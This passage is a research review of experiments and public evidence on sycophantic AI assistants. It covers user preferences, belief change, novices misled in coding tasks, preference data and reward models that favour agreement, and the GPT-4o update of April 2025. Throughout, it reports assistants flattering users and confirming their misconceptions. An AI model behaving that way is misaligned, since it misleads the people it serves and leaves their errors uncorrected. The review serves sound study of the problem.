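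In the experiment, users did not prefer the more sycophantic assistant, so the results don't suggest that user demand would lead companies to make their assistants more sycophantic. On scales from 1 to 5, users rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default-style one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though this could be chance. These differences are very small. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the usefulness rating by 0.18 points.

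Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. The ratings indicate that people did not want more validation than the default-style assistant gave. But the experiment did not test a version less sycophantic than the default, so it can't show whether people would have preferred less.

Naveed and Fain also found no benefit from extra sycophancy. People liked their less agreeable version less, but it was also blunter. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people who tried three assistants preferred the sycophantic one, but the other two were neutral and challenging. All three results would make sense if people enjoy some validation but gain nothing from more than a default assistant provides.

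The preferred level may also depend on the task. Someone who can earn $3 by estimating a tax bill correctly has a reason to want information, and encouragement alone won't help them, but someone who has just fallen out with a friend may want the encouragement itself. Participants in the experiment were more likely to ask for an AI conversation when the task had a correct answer and less likely when it had a moral side, which suggests that they mainly wanted help with the answer.

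### How far the results apply to quarrels and politics

Eight of the thirty tasks involved a moral question, such as how to share money or whether to hide information from a customer. These tasks are the closest to the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, and they provide the least support for convergence. The default-style assistant reduced the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in these tasks, with an interval from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07, so it is unclear whether a default assistant brings people closer together on moral questions. The result does not differ reliably from that for the other tasks, so it is not evidence that moral questions are an exception.

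In a quarrel, an assistant also has little information beyond the user's own account, whereas in the tasks it could do the calculations or point out that share prices fluctuate. If conversations bring people together by supplying information they had overlooked, the effect should be weaker in a quarrel.

Participants had also formed their leanings only moments before the conversation and had little reason to defend them. Changing one's mind about a savings account is easier than admitting one treated someone badly, or giving up an opinion shared by one's friends and political party. One task asked about a public policy that would raise household incomes and cause 10% inflation, but the policy was hypothetical and not associated with any party. No one returned to the same question day after day. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied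 to identity. They also cite evidence that AI may strengthen the tendency to seek confirmation, from an experiment in which people had to discover a hidden rule.

The quarrel experiments, however, differ in design as well as subject. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a conversation, so they couldn't test whether an ordinary assistant makes people surer than they would have been alone. The political experiments had a comparable baseline, and in them GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people significantly more extreme. The political and paid-decision results agree on that point but differ on assistants instructed to be sycophantic. Those assistants made political opinions slightly more extreme but did not move choices apart in the thirty tasks.

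### Novices with a technical problem

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied a sycophantic assistant that often failed to give users useful information. They planted four mistakes in each of two small machine-learning programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted wine quality, and asked 24 undergraduates to improve them. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts, so they were likely to misdiagnose some of the problems.

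Each student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a less sycophantic one. Before starting, they wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program and rated twelve statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers encouraged them to begin by sharing their ideas with the chatbot. After 10 to 15 minutes with it, the students rated the statements again.

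Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, and each had help from another model that knew the planted mistakes and identified the student's misconceptions. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the student, while the other had no such instruction and tended to correct the misconceptions. In tests with 80 questions that contained a mistaken belief, a separate model judged the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the sycophantic one in 23%. On questions without a mistaken belief, the two were about equally accurate.

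The researchers scored each finished program on a scale where 0 meant no improvement and 100 meant as good as a version with every mistake fixed. Students averaged 49 with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 with the sycophantic one. Scores varied widely, and some students who used the sycophantic chatbot must have made their programs worse. But the averages differ by more than three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 24 students.

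The ratings help explain the gap. When students started with wrong beliefs, the less sycophantic chatbot moved them towards the right answer, while the sycophantic one produced no detectable improvement. Neither clearly changed beliefs that were already correct. Bo and colleagues describe this as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions, but the results show more directly that it left them uncorrected, since the sycophantic chatbot did not measurably make the students' beliefs worse.

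Students relied on both chatbots equally often, but according to Bo and colleagues, *over-reliance* took up about 47% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. One student, who later said "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," asked a misguided question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run.

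That difference comes partly from how the researchers defined over-reliance. They counted a stretch of work only if the student asked a mistaken question, the chatbot confirmed the mistake, and the student acted on it. A chatbot that rarely confirms mistakes will therefore produce little over-reliance by this measure, however much its users trust it. The scores of the finished programs do not depend on this definition, so they are better evidence of harm.

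Correction did not always work either. One student believed that a program could not be *overfitting*, or learning the quirks of its examples too closely, because it used only six pieces of information about each person. The less sycophantic chatbot said the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may exaggerate the effect. Ordinary assistants don't receive a list of the user's misconceptions, so the less sycophantic chatbot was probably better at correcting students than a normal one would be. Students also had to state their own theories first, whereas someone who simply asks how to improve a program gives a sycophantic assistant less to agree with. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether students would have done better alone. It does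 show how much worse learners can do when an assistant goes along with a mistake it could have corrected.

### Whether users noticed

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve reported no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. The students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, although a sample this small could have missed a moderate difference. However, they reported that the less sycophantic chatbot offered more alternative ideas, and they were more inclined to believe that their program had improved after using it.

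Some students noticed that the conversations had gone differently but blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked it open-ended questions. Another said they had been too absorbed in the problem to compare the two. Similarly, players in Lee's trivia experiments stopped doubting a flattering computer when they had a second task to do. Knowledge probably matters too, because a student who does not know the answer can't easily tell whether the chatbot is confirming a correct answer or just agreeing with them.

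People can recognise sycophancy when they are looking for it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated chatbots for sycophancy and gave the highly sycophantic ones much higher scores than the others (d = 2.32). Bo and colleagues gave their students no hint that the chatbots differed in sycophancy, which is closer to everyday use.

Heavier users of AI were less affected by the sycophantic chatbot, and the same seemed true of regular users in the paid decisions. Bo and colleagues' estimates imply that sycophancy lowered the accuracy of students' confidence by about 22 points among lighter users and about 4 among heavier ones, compared with the other chatbot. But most of the 24 students used AI every day, so the figure for lighter users is based on very few people. Heavier users were also no more likely to notice the sycophancy, so if experience did protect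 them, it was not by helping them identify it.

### When agreement is obvious

An earlier experiment found that sycophancy makes people trust an assistant less. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used the standard version of ChatGPT and half used a version designed to agree with whatever they said. Participants gave an initial answer and then a final answer to each question. Before giving their final answer, they had to consult the assistant on the first question but could choose whether to do so on the other two.

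Of the 50 people using standard ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 using the agreeing version. Carro interprets this as a fall in trust from 94% to 58%. The difference is too large to be chance, but people could have stopped for a reason other than distrust. An assistant that repeats a user's own guess about Napoleon gives them no new information, so they have little reason to ask it whether or not they trust it.

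Carro also tested whether people objected to the agreement itself or only to the mistakes it caused. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. Among users of the agreeing assistant, self-reported trust fell significantly only in the half who learned the answers, which suggests that discovering the mistakes mattered. But of the 16 people in the other half who kept using the assistant to the end, 15 said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and most of the 16 gave its tendency to agree as the reason. People could therefore recognise the pattern without knowing the answers, and continued use is a poor measure of trust.

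Carro acknowledges that the agreement was deliberately exaggerated, and many participants blamed the unusual instructions or the customised version rather than assistants in general. Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, either for not following the instructions or because the agreeing assistant had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The result therefore applies to an assistant that agreed with people every time, which commercial assistants don't usually do.

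Later experiments show that sycophancy does not always reduce trust. Bo and colleagues tested a subtler version on students, using problems they could not easily check, and the students rated both chatbots as similarly reliable. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted an agreeing assistant more than a disapproving one, whereas Carro used ordinary ChatGPT as the comparison. Sun and Wang found hints that agreement seems less genuine when it comes with compliments, but their estimates were imprecise. Users have good reason to distrust an assistant that obviously agrees with them on a question of fact, such as the month of Napoleon's death, because the answer does not depend on their guess, but an assistant that takes their side in a quarrel could be right.

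## Choosing between assistants and using one for three weeks

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's responses after one short conversation. Someone who asks an assistant for personal advice several times a week may tire of its agreement, or may get used to it and find friends less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues investigated these possibilities in five preregistered experiments with 3,075 people in the United States. The assistants all ran on GPT-4o, and the conversations were about personal situations.

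### What people want from friends and get from an assistant

In the first experiment, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice about. Some then rated how important it would be to receive various kinds of support from a person close to them, including sympathy and other emotional support, esteem support (which makes people feel better about themselves), information, and certainty about what to do. The others rated the same kinds of support from an AI chatbot. People typically associated emotional and esteem support with close friends and family. Praise and agreement both give esteem support, so an agreeing assistant might provide something people usually look for from those close to them.

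In the second experiment, 391 people discussed their own situations with either an agreeing or a neutral assistant. Those with the agreeing one reported receiving more emotional and esteem support, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as the support people expect from close friends and family. The experiment shows that agreement adds to the support people feel they get from an assistant, but it didn't compare that support with what a friend would give, since nobody in it talked to a friend.

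In the third experiment, 592 people first named the person they would normally ask for advice about their situation. They then discussed it with one of the two assistants and predicted what it would be like to discuss it with that person. Users of the agreeing assistant expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, regardless of how close they were to that person.

One reading is that a friend who asks awkward questions seems like hard work after an assistant that accepts everything at once. Another is that the prediction was accurate, because someone who has just heard that they were right to cut off a sister may now hold a view that their best friend would dispute. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings because it ended before anyone had the conversation.

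### Three weeks of advice

The longest experiment included 1,364 people, whom Ibrahim and colleagues recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. The challenging assistant had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

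People with an assistant had four conversations a week, twelve in all. They chose each topic from a list of 16, and each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns. Every topic involved something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose these topics because uncritical approval could do harm and because the three assistants would differ most on them. A user who mostly asks for recipes would probably be affected less.

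Each week, participants rated how likely they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from people close to them. Users of the agreeing assistant became nearly as likely to turn to it as to friends and family. The gap was smaller for them than for users of the neutral assistant (Cohen's d = 0.19).

Users of the agreeing assistant were also less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. For these weekly measures, Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the effect size d from the spread of people's averages over several weeks. Averages vary less than single answers, so both effects would look slightly smaller by the usual calculation.

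The difference in satisfaction could mean that the agreeing assistant made people less satisfied, or that the neutral one made them more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see a friend's side. The group with no assistant answered only the first and last surveys, so there are no weekly ratings from it to compare. In their separate experiment on blame, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that a single agreeing conversation turns people against the other party, so the reason for the lower satisfaction remains unclear.

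The agreeing and neutral groups did not differ detectably in how much time they reported spending with others, their humility about their own opinions, or their tendency to rate themselves as better than average. Rathje and colleagues did find inflated self-ratings after a single political conversation, so the inflation may be brief, or agreement about a doubtful personal decision may flatter people less than agreement about politics. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 340 people. With groups that size, the lack of a detectable difference makes a medium-sized effect unlikely, but the study could have missed effects as small as those on satisfaction and advice-seeking.

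About 84% of people with an assistant completed all twelve sessions, and drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the assistants. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI advice at the start.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) later analysed the chat logs in *LLMs as Oracles*. They counted messages that asked the assistant for a judgement, an interpretation, a decision or a script on a personal question, as opposed to information for making up one's own mind. Among 95,405 messages from 1,015 people, the share was 5.4% with the agreeing assistant, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the neutral one. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, since the share was about as high with the challenging assistant. Both took a position on the user's conduct, and people may ask for more verdicts from an assistant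 that gives them. The trend over the three weeks did not differ between the assistants, so there is no sign that agreement made people increasingly reliant on the assistant for decisions.

The assistants kept no memory between sessions, whereas many commercial products now store information about their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* that stored user profiles can make models more agreeable. Three weeks with such a product could therefore have a stronger effect, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

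### Whether feeling understood explains the effects

Ibrahim and colleagues explain all of these results the same way. An agreeing assistant makes people feel understood without having to explain themselves, and friends and relatives then seem to demand more effort and offer less in return.

They examined part of this explanation in the experiment about confidants, where they had asked people how helpful and easy the conversation with the assistant was, how certain they felt after it and how well the assistant understood them. They used mediation analysis, as Sun and Wang did for trust, to test whether these impressions accounted for the extra effort people expected with a friend.

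People were not randomly assigned to feel understood, so the association between that feeling and their expectations could have another cause. Someone whose friends have recently let them down may be especially grateful for an attentive chatbot and also expect little from those friends. The analysis would count this as evidence that feeling understood by the chatbot changed the person's view of their friends. The randomised comparison does not have this problem, because people with disappointing friends were equally likely to get either assistant.

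An experiment could test this explanation by varying understanding separately from agreement. One assistant could restate the user's problem accurately without taking a side, while another could take the user's side in general terms that show little grasp of the details. If the effect comes from feeling understood, the first assistant should make users' friends seem more demanding.

### Choosing among three assistants

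In the fifth experiment, 500 people discussed a personal situation with the agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants, one at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues labelled the assistants only as Models A, B and C, and varied which assistant got which label. After three turns with each, people chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

Just over half of the participants (54.6%, 95% confidence interval about 50% to 59%) chose the agreeing assistant, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. The preference is therefore real, but almost half chose an assistant that did not automatically take their side. Neither the topic nor which assistant people tried first had a detectable effect on the result.

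People who chose the agreeing assistant were more likely than those who chose either of the others to say the one they chose understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say the one they chose was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people did not choose the agreeing assistant for the quality of its advice, since the three groups did not differ detectably in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. But usefulness may have mattered to those who chose the agreeing assistant as much as it did to everyone else. People also gave their reasons after choosing, and may not know exactly what swayed them.

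Asking people to choose between assistants provides information that separate ratings do not. In most of the experiments on quarrels and politics, each person used only one assistant. Two people who like their assistants equally may still rate them 5 and 6 because they use the scale differently. When each person tries all three assistants and picks one, those differences don't affect the result. Counting choices also gives each person equal weight, whereas a few strong reactions can shift an average rating. If six people slightly prefer one assistant and four greatly prefer another, the second may have the higher average even though most people would choose the first.

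However, a choice does not show how much people care about the difference. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing the agreeing assistant, and they were not offered an ordinary default assistant. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that people chose agreeing chatbots over disagreeing ones. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which chatbot they wanted for a later task, making a default-style assistant more sycophantic did not make it more popular.

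### Whether the appeal fades

Three turns give only a first impression, so a longer study is a better test of whether people tire of an assistant that always agrees. Over the three-week study, users felt increasingly understood by the assistant, while their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. This suggests that they did not tire of its agreement, since they should have felt less understood if they had.

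But the rise may not be due to agreement. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The assistants differed in what they knew about the user, not in how much they praised or agreed. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness all rose by about 0.15 points per session, whichever assistant people had. Repeated use alone can therefore improve people's opinion of an assistant.

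A four-week experiment found that the appeal of a friendlier assistant faded. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the UK talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied how much the assistant behaved like someone seeking a relationship, with behaviours such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the user. They added or subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity to set this behaviour at one of five levels, from coldly formal to intensely sociable.

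In the first session, users rated the sociable, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal, relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. The sociable versions lost about 0.17 points per session and the formal ones gained about 0.19, so roughly half of the narrowing came from users finding the formal versions more engaging over time. An experiment that ended after the first session would have overestimated users' lasting preference for the sociable versions.

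Users of the relationship-seeking versions did, however, show more attachment. They felt sadder when conversations ended, increasingly so over the month, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the assistant's style had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later. People's enjoyment of an assistant and their desire to return to it may therefore change in opposite directions.

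But people in this experiment felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the relationship-seeking versions, which conflicts with the rise that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The measures differ, because Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected and with the impression that the AI was aware of one's thoughts. The assistants differed too. People may tire of a chatbot that jokes and claims to have had a childhood, but not of one that endorses their decisions. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied sociability and agreement separately over several weeks.

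Moderate sociability was more appealing than either extreme, much as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest for validation. A month of relationship-seeking conversations had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health compared with relationship-avoiding ones. The interval for emotional health is −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm.

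### Other experiments over several weeks

No other experiment of a week or longer appears to have compared a generally agreeable assistant with a neutral one, but a few have tested something similar. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an assistant that occasionally disagreed with its users. The 3,160 participants, all registered voters, used a purpose-built assistant for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

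The assistant rarely voiced its disagreement. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. Even so, compared with users of the unmodified assistant, its users rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and 0.14 points lower for how much they wanted to keep using it. The two groups trusted their assistants about equally and sent about as many messages, but the message count is weak evidence of loyalty because the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

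Users may have penalised the assistant slightly for disagreeing, or for steering them towards politics when they had not raised it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't test an assistant that kept slipping in arguments supporting the user's view, which might have annoyed people just as much.

The effect on opinions was also small, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation that openly argued against the user's view. The effect of agreement would be limited in the same way in ordinary use, since an assistant can only reinforce an opinion that comes up.

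The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment there with 296 first-semester students. Some chatted daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate their feelings and check in on them. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, although Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did.

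After the experiment, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot. Continuing was voluntary and took effort, but students with a human partner may have done so partly out of obligation, since a fellow student who is expecting a message is harder to drop than a chatbot. The experiment had no chatbot that listened without validating, so it can't show how much validation contributed to the better mood.

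Other long experiments varied features less related to praise. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people, compared text with voice, and compared different kinds of conversation. The assigned condition had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but lonelier people may have been more inclined to use it.

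If agreeing and neutral assistants both take time away from friends, none of these comparisons between them will show it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. They also blocked the users' access to more than thirty assistants.

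Compared with the one-day group, people who went without for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and had more in-person contact with others (by 0.18). Their satisfaction with their social interactions also rose (by 0.14), but this difference was not quite statistically significant. About 8% of their written comments described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

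In the three-week study, agreement therefore had no detectable effect on time with others beyond any effect of a neutral assistant, which is not evidence that assistants have no effect on social life. Agreement probably played little part in Zhao and colleagues' results, because 84% of their participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants also knew that they had given up AI, and some may have made an effort to see friends because they expected to benefit from the break.

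## Evidence from assistants in public use

Unlike participants in experiments, people in everyday life choose their own assistant, rate its replies if they feel like it, and complain when it changes. These reactions come from very large numbers of people, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what caused them. The reactions also influence the assistants, because companies use people's approval in training.

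### How approval becomes part of training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it on ideal replies written by people or other models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-rated replies more likely.

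People's approval influences an assistant's training through the scores given to replies. Suppose a model writes two replies to a user who shouted at their flatmate, one recommending an apology and the other saying none is due. A paid worker reads both and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of such choices to train a second model, called a *reward model* or *preference model*, to predict which reply people would pick. This model can then score any number of replies that no person has read. If the workers favour replies that take the user's side, the reward model will tend to score such replies higher, and training will push the assistant towards writing them.

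OpenAI scores replies for correctness, helpfulness, safety and consistency with its published rules for model behaviour, as well as for user approval. How sycophantic the assistant becomes depends partly on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

### What people's choices reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known analysis of such choices. It begins by showing that five assistants, all now long out of date, often deferred to users. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

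To see whether human choices encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the workers' choices from the features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

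Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. If the replies are equal on every feature, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A has more of one feature with a weight of 0.24 and the replies are otherwise equal, the probability is 56%, which is about the largest effect that any feature had. Other things being equal, the workers slightly favored replies that matched the user's views, and they also favored truthful ones. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first.

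Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply agreeing with the misconception above a bare correction in 95% of cases. That comparison favoured the agreeing reply, because it was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the correction came with no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

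Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was difficult. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake and had no internet access, so their errors suggest that people can't always tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth, which is different from enjoying agreement.

Training on such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the replies that its preference model scored highest reduced others. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

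Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later asked whether the agreement that people reward is unjustified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they analysed three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
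|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When two replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user was right, which means much of the agreement people rewarded was warranted.

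When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable reply had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 3-point advantage in Anthropic's data, but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users who compared replies for themselves, while Anthropic's workers only imagined being the user. People may find unwarranted agreement more persuasive when it concerns their own lives, but this is only a guess because the datasets also differ in topics and models.

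Developers now also use AI judges in place of people, and these judges can introduce sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose grading criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the same model trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that AI judges can increase sycophancy, but not how often they do.

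### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon noticed the over-the-top flattery. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

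OpenAI published two explanations for the sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, published on 2 May, attributes it to a combination of changes in how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse. It did not report testing the changes separately, so this explanation is an informed judgment.

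Unlike a crowdworker choosing between two replies, a user who gives a thumbs-up is the target of any praise, usually sees only one reply, and decides whether to rate it at all. Since targets of flattery judge it more kindly than onlookers do, thumbs data could be expected to favor flattery more than crowdworkers' choices do. OpenAI's two accounts don't compare these kinds of feedback.

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests that guided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone. In a small A/B test, where some users got the update and others kept the old version, those who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

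The A/B test is the closest thing to an experiment in this episode, and its result conflicts with the public complaints. Perhaps most users liked the update and a minority complained. Users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it, or felt uneasy in ways that ratings and usage figures did not record. They may also have liked other improvements in the update. OpenAI released neither the test results nor the number of complaints, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations are right.

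OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

### GPT-5 and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On fixed prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

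These are relative reductions, so a 75% drop in sycophancy could mean a fall from 40% of replies to 10% or from 4% to 1%. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, some of the improvement may reflect that grader's quirks. When Cheng and colleagues tried GPT-5 on their live chats, it still sided with users about as often as the agreeing assistant did.

When GPT-5 became the default, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice.

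The protesters wanted to swap a less sycophantic model for a more sycophantic one, but the reasons they gave were more varied than missing the flattery. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person who had named their AI companion wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business. Others objected to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

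In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, using GPT-4o mini to sort them. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
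| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Praise and agreement are not among these categories, although either could be part of emotional support or an appealing style. A person who says that GPT-4o understood them may mean that it remembered their situation, wrote warmly, or always took their side. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a three-way choice, those who picked the agreeing assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best. Agreement may therefore have been part of what people missed, even if few said so.

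GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides sycophancy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend, and an English-speaking user who complained that the new one struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Fortune (2026) adds that protesters blamed new safeguards, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. To find out whether flattery mattered, OpenAI would have had to give some users a version of GPT-4o that was equally warm but less sycophantic.

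The posts also came from few people. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted almost ten times each on average. Lai warns that people may exaggerate grief or anger when writing for an audience. Users who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to post under a hashtag for keeping the old model.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. The figure is a poor measure of how many would have preferred GPT-4o if it had still been the default, because most people had to do without it or go looking for it.

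### Warmer models and personality settings

OpenAI responded to the protest by making its newer models warmer and easier to adjust. OpenAI wrote in the retirement notice that some paying users had needed time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It used this feedback to develop GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. This partly fulfilled a promise OpenAI had made after the April update.

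According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January 2026 and its replies more measured in February. In March it reduced teasing phrases at the end of GPT-5.3's replies, such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it made GPT-5.5 sound more natural in everyday conversation. The notes give no sycophancy scores for these updates, so they don't show whether the models became more agreeable as they became warmer.

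Sun and Wang's instructions made an assistant warm without making it agree, but separating warmth from agreement in training may be harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

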